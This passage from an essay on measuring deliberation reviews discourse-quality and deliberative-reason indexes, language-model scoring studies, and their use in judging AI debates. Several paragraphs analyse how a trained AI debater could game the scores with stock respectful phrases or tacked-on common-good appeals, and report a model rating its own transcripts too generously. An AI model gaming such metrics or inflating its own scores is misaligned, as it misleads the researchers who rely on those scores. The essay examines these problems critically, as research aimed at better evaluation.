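Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On level of justification the coders agreed 73% of the time, against about 30% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.62. On counterarguments they agreed 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.56 because few speeches faced any counterargument and they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. Kappa for the other dimensions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84,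 apart from two on which every speech got the same code because nobody complained of an interruption or offered a compromise.

These are good results for a first test, although coders who hadn't designed the scales might agree less. The results also don't show that the scales measure good deliberation. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) make this point about their own index in *Conclusion and research outlook*, and say only that they are encouraged by how well theories of deliberation explained its variation across parliaments.

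The designers expected the dimensions to rise and fall together, which would let researchers add them into one score. In the Commons debate, justification, appeals to the common good and respect for groups did so. Respect for other people's demands moved in the opposite direction, though that comparison was based on only nine speeches. Steiner and colleagues later found that speakers who gave sophisticated justifications did not always show respect, and the researchers often had to analyse the dimensions separately.

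### A debate about the heart medication, coded line by line

Suppose two AI debaters argue about the man with the heart medication. Debater A has to defend keeping his secret, and debater B has to defend telling his wife.

A opens with "The assistant should keep his secret, because he told it in confidence." A makes a demand and gives a reason, but doesn't explain why a confidence should outweigh the danger, so coders give justification a 1. They leave the dimension for responding to counterarguments blank because there aren't any yet.

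B replies: "It should tell her. If he collapses, she will probably be the one who finds him, and she could tell the ambulance crew at once that he had stopped the drug. Confidentiality is just an excuse for letting a man die." The second sentence links B's demand to a benefit, which makes one complete reason and scores 2. The last sentence disparages both A's argument, which scores 1, and A's demand, which scores 0.

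A answers: "My opponent raises an important point. But people who fear exposure stop confiding, and then nobody can urge them to go back on their medicine. He is also a competent adult, and telling his wife would invite her to overrule a choice that is his to make. Society is better off when people can speak freely to an assistant." The answer scores a 3 for giving two complete reasons, and its last sentence is an appeal to the common good. The first sentence scores a 3 for counterarguments, although A never mentions the ambulance crew. A strict coder might score counterarguments 0 because of that omission, and such cases help explain why coders agree less on this dimension.

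B ends with "Then give him a week to tell her himself, and tell her only if he doesn't." This is a compromise on the matter at hand, so B scores 2 for constructive politics. B gives no reason for the compromise and does not respond to A's arguments, so B scores 0 for both justification and counterarguments.

| | A's first speech | B's first speech | A's second speech | B's second speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
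| Participation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Content of justification | 1 | 1 | 2a | 1 |
| Respect for groups | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for demands | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | – | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Constructive politics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Steenbergen and colleagues built their basic index for the Commons debate by adding level of justification, respect for groups, and one point for any appeal to the common good. On this index, the four speeches score 2, 3, 5 and 1. The compromise scores lowest, although many people would call it the most useful thing either debater said. The codes also don't depend on whether the claims are true. If research showed that people keep confiding in assistants that expose them, A's second speech would be much weaker but would still score 5.

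### How high is high enough?

A researcher who scores an AI debate at 5 still has to decide whether 5 is a good score. John Dryzek complained in 2007 that it was hard to tell whether any of the discussions scored so far met a theoretical standard, and called the index used to score them "just a comparative measure". Bächtiger and Lindell quote this complaint in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* and try to answer it by looking for a best case to compare other cases with. They don't set a pass mark, because there is no theoretical threshold for how many speeches must contain a complete reason before a debate counts as reasoned.

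Bächtiger and Lindell chose a Swiss parliamentary committee that discussed a new constitutional article on languages in the 1990s. It met behind closed doors, the issue was not very divisive, and members wanted a result that every language group could accept. Independent coders had singled out four of its sessions as close to the deliberative ideal. Bächtiger and Lindell compared these sessions with debates from four national parliaments and with thirteen discussion groups from EuroPolis, a Deliberative Poll on immigration that brought citizens from across Europe to Brussels in 2009.

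| Share of speeches | Four best Swiss sessions | Parliaments of Switzerland, Germany, the US and the UK | EuroPolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more complete reasons | 68% | 39% | 10% |
| Appeal to the common good | 31% | 15% | 16% |
| Explicit respect | 39% | 12% | 16% |
| Disrespect | 7% | 24% | 4% |

The citizens gave far fewer complete reasons than the politicians but were disrespectful much less often. Bächtiger and Lindell doubt that one standard should apply to both. They think public parliamentary debate exists mainly to set out extended reasoning, so a low respect score there may not be a fault.

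The benchmark gives the numbers a scale, but it is still comparative. Observers chose the four sessions because the discussion looked good to them, and nobody showed that the committee's article was better than the one a worse discussion would have produced. The benchmark is also an odd model for AI debate, because the committee's members wanted to agree, while AI debaters try to defeat each other.

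### Do better-scoring discussions lead to better changes of mind?

Steenbergen and colleagues deliberately left open whether good discussion produces good decisions, and called for research on the question. One way to start is to study what changes people's opinions. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2014), in *Deliberative and non-deliberative persuasion*, used EuroPolis to separate two possible causes. In deliberative persuasion, participants respond to statements backed by reasons. In non-deliberative persuasion, they move towards whichever position speakers repeat most often. Surveys before and after can't distinguish the two, so the researchers linked participants' opinions to what people had said in the discussions. The same design would suit AI debate, where a judge might follow the side with the better reasons or the side that restated its answer in every round.

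*Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2016) reports an experiment in Geneva that gives a reason to worry about the second kind of change. Residents discussed whether foreigners should have more political rights. Some had to take a position at the start, some did not, and some reflected first. Opinions changed most among those who did not have to take a position at the start, but in that group the deliberation was poor, participants learned nothing measurable, and group influence was strongest.

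A change of opinion without learning counts against a discussion by Fishkin's standard of informed judgement. If participants changed their opinions because others in the room held a different view, they were conforming. The experiment shows that researchers can't use the amount of opinion change to measure the quality of a discussion. It doesn't prove that poor discussion caused the larger change, because the procedure may have affected both.

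Scores can also improve without any extra change. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,173 people in the United States discussed one of three policies by text chat in groups of three. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and live facial recognition by police. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, watching an unrelated video, or working alone through written questions about their own view, what they knew or were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemma 4 31B, was instructed to help people examine their reasons and imagine the other side's, without trying to persuade them.

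Groups prepared by the chatbot scored higher on an adapted version of the DQI than groups that had watched the video. The gap was 0.31 standard deviations, so about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone had no detectable effect. The chatbot's advantage came from groups whose members disagreed at the start (0.38 standard deviations) and disappeared in groups whose members were all on the same side.

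The researchers also asked people to rate their stances on a seven-point scale at the start, after the preparation and after the discussion. Over the whole session, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points in the chatbot condition, 0.76 after writing alone and 0.79 after the video. The direction of change was the same in all three conditions, but the timing differed. About 30% of the chatbot users changed their rating before the discussion began, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The video group then moved more during the discussion.

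Li and colleagues reasonably take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people towards one side. The same totals also mean that a real improvement in the transcripts did not change how far, or in which direction, people's opinions moved. People's reasons for their opinions may still have improved, but a survey that records only their stance can't show this.

### Scoring by machine

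Human coding is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Maike Behrendt and colleagues built one of the best-known tools, AQuA, in 2024. According to *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), AQuA uses small language models trained to detect 20 features of German online comments and combines the results into one score. Researchers have since applied it to groups of AI systems. Liu objects to the single score because it hides differences between dimensions, as when a comment is well reasoned but contemptuous.

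Newer systems use a general-purpose language model to assign scores according to the written coding rules. How well this works depends on the dimension and the material, and the results for level of justification vary widely. The studies use different statistics, so small differences between their results mean little, but on every one of these statistics 1 is perfect and values near 0 are very poor.

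| Study | Material | Who agreed with whom | Agreement on level of justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steenbergen and colleagues | 56 speeches in the House of Commons | Two human coders | 0.62 |
| Liu | 200 extracts from House of Commons debates | Two human coders | 0.78 |
| Liu | The same extracts | Four models with one human coder | 0.74 |
| Li and colleagues | 89 chat messages | One model with a panel of three people | 0.74 |
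| Shizgal and colleagues | 100 Israeli committee meetings | Six models | 0.08 |
| Jang and colleagues | 105 turns by AI agents | Two human coders | 0.19 |
| Jang and colleagues | 630 turns by AI agents | Two models | 0.27 |

Liu reports the most encouraging results. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the lead human coder almost as closely as a second human coder did. On counterarguments, agreement was equally poor for people and models, at 0.48. Liu suspects the wording of the scale is more to blame than the models. Liu had already dropped participation, content of justification and constructive politics because they were unsuitable for scoring single speeches.

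In the self-reflection experiment, Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. To guard against a biased scorer, Li and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.1 Pro and checked a sample against a human panel. Total scores for single messages correlated fairly well with the panel's, at 0.70. On respect for groups, the model and the panel gave the same code to 73% of messages, but the correlation was only 0.05, because most messages got the same middle code and the two didn't agree on which ones were unusual. The total score can therefore be useful even when one of its parts carries almost no information.

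In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) ask whether the scales themselves are the problem. Their Computational Discourse Quality Index (C-DQI) is a method for writing new scales and applying them with language models. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, applied the original DQI and five alternatives that language models had drafted from academic papers, sample transcripts or both. The researchers split each committee transcript from the Israeli parliament into segments of up to 1,500 words, and each model scored every segment on every dimension. The final score is the average over segments and then over dimensions.

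Agreement among the models averaged 0.40 on the original index and 0.57 to 0.58 on the three sets of scales based on transcripts. Those sets included dimensions such as procedural decorum, which is easier to recognise than a complete reason. The original index was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for single speeches, and a 1,500-word segment may contain dozens, some with reasons and some without.

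More agreement didn't mean a more valid measure. Shizgal and colleagues compared each index with an overall rating of the discussion, based on labels from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which judged every run of three turns as good or bad deliberation. All six indexes correlated with that rating at 0.59 to 0.66, and scales drafted from academic papers had the highest correlation. GPT-6 Luna matched human labels on 82% of a test set of 50, but the researchers had first discarded exchanges on which their annotators disagreed. The comparison with human labels therefore covers the clearer cases, and the comparison across the full set of transcripts is between models' scores and another model's labels.

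Discussions written by AI seem to be especially hard to score. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play Korean citizens who discussed policy in groups of six. The transcripts resemble what AI debaters produce, although this isn't AI debate because no judge picks a winner. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, now superseded by GPT-6.2 Sol. When it scored its own discussions, it rated their justification 2.75 out of 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same turns an average of 1.95, so the researchers excluded GPT-6 Sol as a scorer.

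Using independent scorers avoids the bias of models rating themselves, but the scores are still uncertain. Claude and Gemini agreed less on justification (kappa 0.27) than on respect (0.66). Two of the researchers then coded 105 turns by hand and agreed no better on justification (kappa 0.19), with average scores of 1.36 and 2.39. On the same scale, counting any speech with two or more complete reasons as a 3, the EuroPolis citizens average about 1.3 and the four best Swiss sessions about 2.5. The first coder's scores therefore suggest that the AI agents justified their claims about as well as ordinary citizens, while the second's put them close to the best deliberation that Bächtiger and Lindell could find. Scorers probably disagree because nearly every turn from a fluent model sounds reasoned, so they have to judge whether the links between reasons and conclusions are complete.

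### What an adversarial contest does to the scores

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflect openness to persuasion. In ordinary discussions, 47% of the agents changed sides. In other groups, the researchers either told each agent its side in one line or had it open by arguing for that side, and no agent changed sides. These groups scored higher than the ordinary discussions on both justification (1.98 against 1.94) and respect (1.95 out of 2 against 1.25). In another comparison, agents who never saw anyone else's words scored at least as high on both measures as agents in a real exchange.

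An AI debater with an assigned answer is much like the agents who never changed their positions. This is not a defect in itself, because the judge is the one meant to be open to persuasion. But a coder who finds respect in the debaters' words can't tell from it whether anyone listened, because it only shows the debaters' manner.

The debate format makes participation scores uninformative, because the protocol gives both debaters the same turns and nobody can interrupt. The rules also keep scores for constructive politics close to zero. B's proposal to give the man a week, for example, would be a mistake in a real AI debate, because the judge has to choose between keeping the secret and telling the wife, and the proposal concedes that telling her at once is too hasty. The Commons debate also scored zero on this dimension throughout, so the problem isn't limited to AI debate.

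A trained debater could most easily raise its scores on justification and respect. If judges favour arguments with two complete reasons, training will produce such arguments, and they will earn the top score for justification. Respect is even easier to imitate. In the Commons debate, a minister earned the top code for counterarguments by telling an opponent that she "raises an important issue" and that a review was looking into it. A debater could learn to open every turn with such a phrase. If judges enjoy scorn, training will instead lower the respect scores. In both cases the scores reflect the judge's taste. A developer who used the index itself as a reward would encourage more imitation.

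Appeals to the common good are just as easy to add, and on some value questions they are out of place. The strongest argument for keeping the man's secret may be that the decision is his, whatever would be best for most people. A debater who makes only this argument gets a lower code than one who adds a sentence about society.

Authenticity, the rule that Steenbergen and colleagues left out of their index, is easier to study in AI debaters than in politicians. A coder can't know what a member of parliament really thinks, but an experimenter knows which answer each debater had to defend and can ask the same model beforehand which answer it would choose. The model's reply may not be a settled belief, but it lets researchers compare sincere and assigned advocacy, which they could not do with the index.

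For AI debate, low scores are therefore more useful than high ones, which show only that the judge received arguments of the right form. If neither debater gives a complete reason, or both ignore every counterargument, the judge has little to reason with, and an experimenter can discard or repeat the debate.

The scales are more informative when they are used to score whoever decides, whether a person or a system. A judge can write a short explanation of the verdict, and coders can then check whether it links the reasons to the conclusion and addresses the losing side's best argument. This comes closer to Habermas's idea than scoring the advocates does. But a judge can reach a verdict on other grounds and then write a fair-minded explanation for it, which a language model can do in seconds.

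## Can a change in the reasoning behind a conclusion be measured?

After a debate, a judge can keep the same verdict for different reasons, or change the verdict without changing any of the reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is an attempt to detect such changes from survey answers. It is based on Niemeyer and Dryzek's idea that people who understand an issue in the same way should agree about what to do roughly as much as they agree about the reasons. The index rose in most of the citizens' forums where researchers have used it. But it measures how well a group's answers fit together, which can improve without anyone reasoning better.

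### From survey answers to a score

Participants complete the survey in private, once before they deliberate and once after. They first rate how far they agree with a set of considerations, usually 20 to 40 statements from public debate about the issue. They then rank a smaller set of policies, usually fewer than ten. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from the jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Australian rainforest. One statement was "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree". Another was that the respondent did not care what happened to the road. The five policies ranged from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it and restoring the land.

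Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in *Deliberative Reason Index*, set out the calculation in four steps. The first is to compare every pair of participants twice, once on their ratings of the considerations and once on their rankings of the policies. Each comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the items in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposite. For *m* items without ties,

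*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Suppose judges of the heart medication case rank five options for the AI assistant.

| Option | Judge 1's rank | Judge 2's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Urge the man to tell his wife | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Give him a week to tell her | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Warn her without giving details | 4 | 5 | 1 |
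| Tell her everything | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5.

The second step is to find how far apart the pair's two correlations are. Niemeyer and Veri plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations along the horizontal axis and agreement on policies up the vertical axis. On the diagonal the two are equal. A pair's distance from the diagonal is

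*d* = |*ρ*(policies) − *ρ*(considerations)| / √2

The third step gives each person a score. If *D* is the average distance for all the pairs that include that person, the score is (*λ* − 2*D*)/*λ*, where *λ* is √2/2. The fourth step averages these scores over the group. The square roots cancel, which leaves a much simpler formula:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, prints the index in this form and gives its range as −1 to 1. The upper limit is right, but small groups can score below −1. If four judges rate every consideration identically, but two rank the policies in one order and two in the reverse order, four of the six pairs have a gap of 2, the average gap is 1.33, and the index is −1.67. For twelve judges split evenly, the index is −1.18, and it approaches −1 as the group grows. Niemeyer and Veri acknowledge in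 a footnote that single pairs can lie further out than *λ*, but argue that the average soon settles at that limit. Their argument is little help with a panel of three or four judges. Real groups mostly score above 0, so the error in the lower limit hardly affects the published results.

A researcher who uses software for the calculation should also say which version of the formula they used. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a package for the statistics language R, uses an "adjusted" formula by default and keeps the original as an option, but its manual doesn't print either formula.

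### How three judges can score higher and still disagree

Suppose a third judge joins, and the three pairs compare as follows before a debate.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Judges 1 and 3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Judges 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.23, so the index is 0.53. Judges 1 and 3 cause most of the inconsistency, because they rank the policies fairly similarly although their reasons differ somewhat. Their individual scores are 0.30 and 0.40, while Judge 2 scores 0.90.

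Now suppose that after the debate every gap is 0.1. The index rises to 1 − 0.2, or 0.80, even though the third gap has grown slightly. This could happen if, for example, the judges kept their reasons but changed their rankings, so that the policy correlations became 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2. Average agreement on policies would then fall from 0.33 to 0.20. Judges 1 and 3 would have found out that they disagree, and this would raise the index, as it should if the aim of deliberation is to clarify disagreement.

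The judges might instead keep their rankings and change their reasons, moving the correlations on considerations to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The index would again be 0.80. They could have noticed reasons they had overlooked, or adopted whatever reasons suited the policies they already liked. The index can't distinguish a change of mind from a rationalisation, so researchers should also report the two sets of correlations. Flechtner does this for citizens' assemblies on three topics, where agreement rose by 0.104 on policies and 0.077 on considerations. The larger rise on policies is some evidence that people were fitting their choices to their reasons, though agreement rose on both.

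The score would also reach 0.80 without any debate if Judge 3 dropped out, leaving one pair with a gap of 0.1.

### What happened in 19 citizens' forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums in Western countries, 17 of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders. The topics included climate policy, energy, genome editing and collections of biological samples for research. Of 722 participants, 387 completed the surveys needed for the analysis. The share who completed them ranged from everyone in some forums to 12 of 86 people in one stakeholder forum, so some group scores describe only a minority of the group.

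The index rose in 16 of the 19 cases, and 11 of those rises were statistically significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test for an increase. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate an average gain of 0.113, which they reasonably call substantial, since scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. The Bloomfield Track jury had the largest gain, from −0.07 to 0.49, and the Australian Citizens' Parliament had the largest fall, from 0.14 to 0.02.

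The Bloomfield case shows why someone might prefer this index to a count of changed opinions. The jurors' policy rankings changed a lot, even though their ratings of the considerations changed relatively little. Niemeyer and Veri explain that jurors had broadly agreed on many considerations from the start, including the value of the rainforest and reef, but campaigners had divided them with misleading claims. Once those claims lost influence, the rankings came to reflect that agreement. A survey of policy preferences alone would have shown only a shift towards closing the road.

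To show that deliberation caused the gains, researchers need a control group that answers the same survey twice without deliberating. Only three of the forums had one. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, scores in two deliberating groups rose by 0.19 and 0.24, while the control group's fell from 0.40 to 0.28. In the Australian jury on genome editing, the score rose by 0.13, compared with 0.02 in the control group. These results suggest that deliberation raised the scores, but each group had only about 20 people. They also don't show how much of the gain came from discussion and how much from learning about the subject. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that information alone can raise the index. They say that formal deliberation has at least as strong an effect, although the two effects are hard to separate.

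#### Group building, complexity and policy impact

The forums differed most in group building, the activities at the start that prepare people to work together. Niemeyer and colleagues sort group building into five levels and identify it as the strongest influence on the index. In their regression, index scores differ by 0.076 per level. But the model uses both of each person's scores, and as published it doesn't link group building specifically to the second score. The 0.076 therefore describes how high scores were across the two surveys more than how much they rose. Averaging the published gains at each level measures the rise more directly.

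| Level | What happened at the start | Forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief contact, or straight to the information | 1 | −0.13 |
| 2 | Formal introductions | 3 | +0.04 |
| 3 | A briefing on how to deliberate | 4 | +0.13 |
| 4 | Participants worked out their own rules | 10 | +0.20 |
| 5 | The same, with mindfulness training | 1 | +0.24 |

The pattern holds when the Bloomfield jury is excluded, though the level 4 average falls to 0.16. This doesn't prove that group building caused the gains, because organisers who take trouble over it probably take trouble over other things too. The Uppsala study is a cleaner comparison, since both groups discussed the same issue and answered the same survey. The group with the most elaborate preparation gained only 0.05 more than the group that had a briefing.

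Complexity matters mainly in combination with other features. The researchers rated each issue's complexity from 1 to 4, based on how broad and technical the task was and how large an area it covered. In their final model, an extra level of group building is associated with almost no change in score on an issue rated 1.5, but with a score about 0.10 higher on an issue rated 3. The researchers suggest that people can understand a complex issue in more ways, so people depend more on listening to each other and on dividing the work of judging experts' claims.

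Higher expected policy impact went with better deliberation only on simpler issues, although many practitioners expect people to deliberate better when their conclusions will affect policy. On an issue rated 1.5 for complexity, each step up the five-level scale of expected impact was associated with a score about 0.19 higher, but on one rated 3.5, the score was about 0.07 lower. Niemeyer and colleagues suggest that the prospect of power tempts people to argue strategically. Most of the forums dealt with issues rated around 3, where expected impact made little difference, and only the most extreme levels of impact differed significantly. The model estimates six effects of the forums' features from just 16 forums, so its exact figures deserve little weight. Longer forums did not score higher, and the researchers found no clear effect of age, gender or education.

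Their example of strategic behaviour is a forum on climate change. The most committed climate sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers attended, and abandoned the process once they saw they would not prevail. The index improved after they left. The example is awkward because the researchers code this forum as having no connection to a formal decision. It is also a real case like that of Judge 3, who went home. Anyone comparing scores before and after a debate should therefore include only people who answered both surveys, and report who dropped out.

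### Ways to score well without reasoning

If three copies of one AI model give the same ratings and rankings, every correlation is 1, every gap is 0 and the index is a perfect 1, whether or not any of them considered the arguments. Niemeyer and colleagues in effect treat this as an unrealistic worry for people, since they describe complete agreement on both considerations and policies as rare and say that deliberation shouldn't aim for it. But AI judges could easily agree completely. Flechtner therefore measures diversity separately, as the average distance between participants' answers, and finds that groups of AI agents start with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies.

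Less obviously, people with nothing in common can also score well. Judges 2 and 3 had a perfect gap of 0 in the example because their answers were almost unrelated on both parts of the survey. With 30 statements, people who answered entirely at random would average about 0.1 on the index if they ranked five policies and nearly 0.4 if they ranked ten. The gaps shrink because chance correlations tend to be closer to zero in longer rankings. The score of a group without real attitudes therefore depends on the survey, although Niemeyer and Veri suggest it would be 0. The *deliberr* package includes a permutation test, which shuffles the data thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. A score of 0.4 means little without such a test. Gains between surveys are safer to interpret because both surveys have the same number of items.

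Judges who share a mistake can still score as consistent. Suppose a debater persuades all three judges that stopping the man's heart drug is harmless, and they all move towards keeping his secret. Their reasons and rankings fit together well, so the index may rise. This is possible because Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that involves no outside judgement about the content of the conclusions. They expect good deliberation to expose such mistakes, because participants hold each other to account for factual claims and the organisers provide balanced information and advocates from different sides. These are reasons to trust a well-run forum, but the index still doesn't measure whether the participants' beliefs are true, so researchers need to test factual beliefs separately.

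Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that participants might unconsciously adopt an expert's way of seeing the issue. They think this is unlikely when people hear competing views, and they report no sign that it drove their results. They also see nothing wrong with accepting an expert's view after reflection. The judge in an AI debate also hears competing views, but both may come from the same model and share its assumptions.

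#### Would conformity show up as a fall?

According to Niemeyer and colleagues, conformity should lower the index. If people adopt the group's preferred policy without adopting the reasons for it, they agree more on policies but no more on considerations, so the gap between the two kinds of agreement widens.

This is true for a pair like Judges 1 and 3, who already agreed more on policies than on reasons, but not for a pair with the opposite pattern. Suppose two jurors have a correlation of 0.6 on considerations and 0.1 on policies. If one of them moves towards the other's policy ranking just to fit in, and the policy correlation rises to 0.6, the gap disappears and the index goes up. The researchers themselves report that many forums begin with more agreement on considerations than on policies. The Bloomfield jury, which had the largest gain, began this way.

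Their other replies are better. Participants answer in private, so they gain nothing socially by pretending to agree. The plots show pairs moving towards the diagonal while they still disagree about considerations and policies, which is hard to explain by a wish to fit in. Private answers don't rule out sincere conformity, where someone comes to believe a view because others hold it. But taken together, these observations suggest that conformity probably doesn't explain all of the gains. A researcher can make the same check by looking separately at the pairs who continue to disagree.

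#### When one reason outweighs the rest

The index gives every statement equal weight, but some people don't. Two judges could put 30 considerations in the same order, except that one puts "a promise of confidentiality must never be broken" first and the other puts it last. Their correlation on considerations would still be 0.81. If this one disagreement led them to rank the policies in opposite orders, the gap would be 1.81, close to the maximum of 2. The index would then score them as almost completely inconsistent, even though each judge's choice follows sensibly from their reasons and each understands exactly why the other disagrees.

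A defender could answer that deliberative reason, as Niemeyer and colleagues define it, requires people to take all the relevant considerations into account, so nobody should let a single consideration decide everything. That is a respectable view about value questions, but many people who believe in absolute duties reject it. The stability condition in debate theory is similarly biased towards weighing many considerations.

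Flechtner also notes two broader limits of the index. It does not cover power, recognition, or forms of communication other than stated propositions, which matter to critics such as Young. And it detects only the pattern that reasoning should produce in survey answers. Anything that imitated this pattern would get the same score, so Flechtner treats a good score as necessary but not sufficient for claiming that AI systems deliberate.

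### Who writes the considerations?

Researchers write a new survey for each issue, and their choice of statements can raise or lower the score. Niemeyer and Veri warn that statements can be too general. Almost everyone in the medication case would agree that "health matters" and "trust matters", so a survey full of such statements could give a high score before any discussion. The score can be artificially low if the survey includes irrelevant statements or leaves out one that decides the issue for many people. If some judges want to tell the wife because her husband drives their children to school, and the survey doesn't mention the children, their rankings will differ for no visible reason.

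Scores from different surveys are therefore not strictly comparable, as Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge. Their statistical model allows each forum its own starting level, which helps compare gains but doesn't make a score of 0.5 in one forum equivalent to 0.5 in another.

Even a single survey may suit some people better than others. Niemeyer and Veri compared 43 self-described climate sceptics with 59 non-sceptics before deliberation, and the sceptics scored 0.39 while the non-sceptics scored 0.59. They attribute the difference to poorer reasoning among the sceptics, and cite other research that links deep scepticism to motivated reasoning. The survey could also have contributed, if its statements covered the distinctions that matter to non-sceptics more fully than those that matter to sceptics. The two scores don't show which explanation is right.

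Good surveys take a lot of work because researchers have to interview people, read media coverage, consult interested groups and ideally run several pilot tests. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) tries to automate much of this. The method collects news articles by keyword and uses a language model to convert them into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then sorts the articles by their similarity to sample statements on each part of the issue. A second language model reads the most relevant articles and drafts considerations and policies, which people then assess.

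Flechtner developed the method for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs, whose 100 members met between November 2024 and March 2025. The sample statements covered seven parts of the subject, including hospital planning, health insurance and the lack of incentives for prevention. To check the method, Flechtner also used it to produce a survey on food policy and compared the result with a survey that researchers had written for a Swiss assembly in 2022.

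Automation lets researchers use far more material than a few people could read, and could make surveys more uniform. But the method misses whatever the newspapers leave out. A close match with a survey written by people would show that the method can replace their work, but both surveys might omit the same consideration. The problem is worse for new questions about AI assistants, because there may be little public debate to draw on. Niemeyer and Veri call for particular care in this situation. If an experimenter instead took the statements from the AI debaters' own arguments, the debaters would help decide what counts as a reason, and the survey would omit any consideration that neither found useful for winning.

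### Scoring a judge who decides alone

Most AI debates have one judge, but the index can't score a person alone. An individual's score is an average over pairs, so it depends on who else is in the group. Judge 1 scores 0.30 in a group with Judges 2 and 3 but 0.80 with only Judge 2, even though Judge 1's answers are the same. To use the index, researchers can have several judges read the same debate, or compare one judge with a reference group that has answered the same survey. With a reference group, a low score may mean only that the judge reasons differently from the group, which could be a fault or an insight.

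The usual choice between two answers is also too coarse, because two rankings of two options can only have a correlation of 1 or −1. If two judges have a correlation of 0.3 on considerations, the gap between the two correlations is 0.7 when they choose the same answer and 1.3 when they don't, so they look inconsistent either way. Judges therefore need to rank more options than the two the debaters defend, such as giving the man a week to tell his wife. AI debate also normally gives the judge ready-made answers. Niemeyer and Veri report evidence that developing the options together improves a group's reasoning more than voting on ready-made ones, and that voting on ready-made ones may even harm it.

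## When people deliberate, does argument change value judgements as it changes factual beliefs?

When people discuss a question with a provable answer, someone who has found the answer can usually show the others why it is right, but nobody can do that for a value question. People still often change their minds when they deliberate about value-laden policies, and part of that change is associated with learning facts. There is much less evidence that they respond to the quality of moral arguments.

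People can change their minds because they learn something, conform to the group or reason better, and each cause should produce a different pattern. If they are learning, those who learn most should change most. If they are conforming, they should move towards what others in the group already thought, and the group's opinions should become more alike. If they are reasoning better, good arguments should move them more than bad ones, even when the good arguments favour the other side. Most studies can detect only one or two of these patterns.

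### Why correct answers spread through a group

*Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (Laughlin and Ellis, 1986) distinguishes tasks with a demonstrable answer from tasks of judgement. An answer is demonstrable when four conditions hold: the group shares a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic; it has enough information to settle it; members who are wrong know enough to recognise the correct answer; and whoever has the answer has the ability, motivation and time to show it to them. On mathematics problems, one member with the right answer was generally enough for the whole group to adopt it.

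In the case of the man with the heart medication, a cardiologist could meet all four conditions on the question of how dangerous it is to stop the drug. But the group has no shared system for settling whether the man's assistant should keep the secret, so a member with a good answer can't prove it.

Even on demonstrable tasks, researchers do not fully understand how the answer spreads within a group. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, note that groups perform best, and their members learn most, on these tasks. But few studies have observed groups working on them, so it is unclear how often the members who are right demonstrate the solution rather than just sound confident.

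Kaplan and Miller (1987), in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, had groups discuss either an issue with a correct answer or one that called for a moral or other evaluative position. Groups had to decide either unanimously or by majority. The researchers coded the discussions for the sharing of facts and arguments and for conformity, which they defined broadly to include following unstated norms about how to decide as well as following other people's preferences. Facts and arguments dominated on the issue with a correct answer, while conformity dominated on the issue of judgement. Preferences shifted most when groups had to decide the issue of judgement unanimously.

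This suggests that value questions encourage conformity, but the experiment used only one issue of each kind, and the two may have differed in other ways. The coding also shows what people said, which may not be what changed their minds, since someone who hears several appeals to the majority view can still be persuaded by a single good reason.

The purpose of the discussion also affects what sways people. *Effectiveness of Informational and Normative Influences in Group Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which people exchanged notes with four other group members. The researchers devised the notes to carry either information or social pressure, and told participants that the aim was either to find the best decision or to keep good relations in the group. Information had more influence on people seeking the best decision, while pressure had more influence on those trying to get along.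 Conformity on value questions therefore isn't inevitable. A judge who reads an AI debate alone, with instructions to decide well, should be less exposed to social pressure than a panel of judges who have to agree.

### What changed during a weekend on crime

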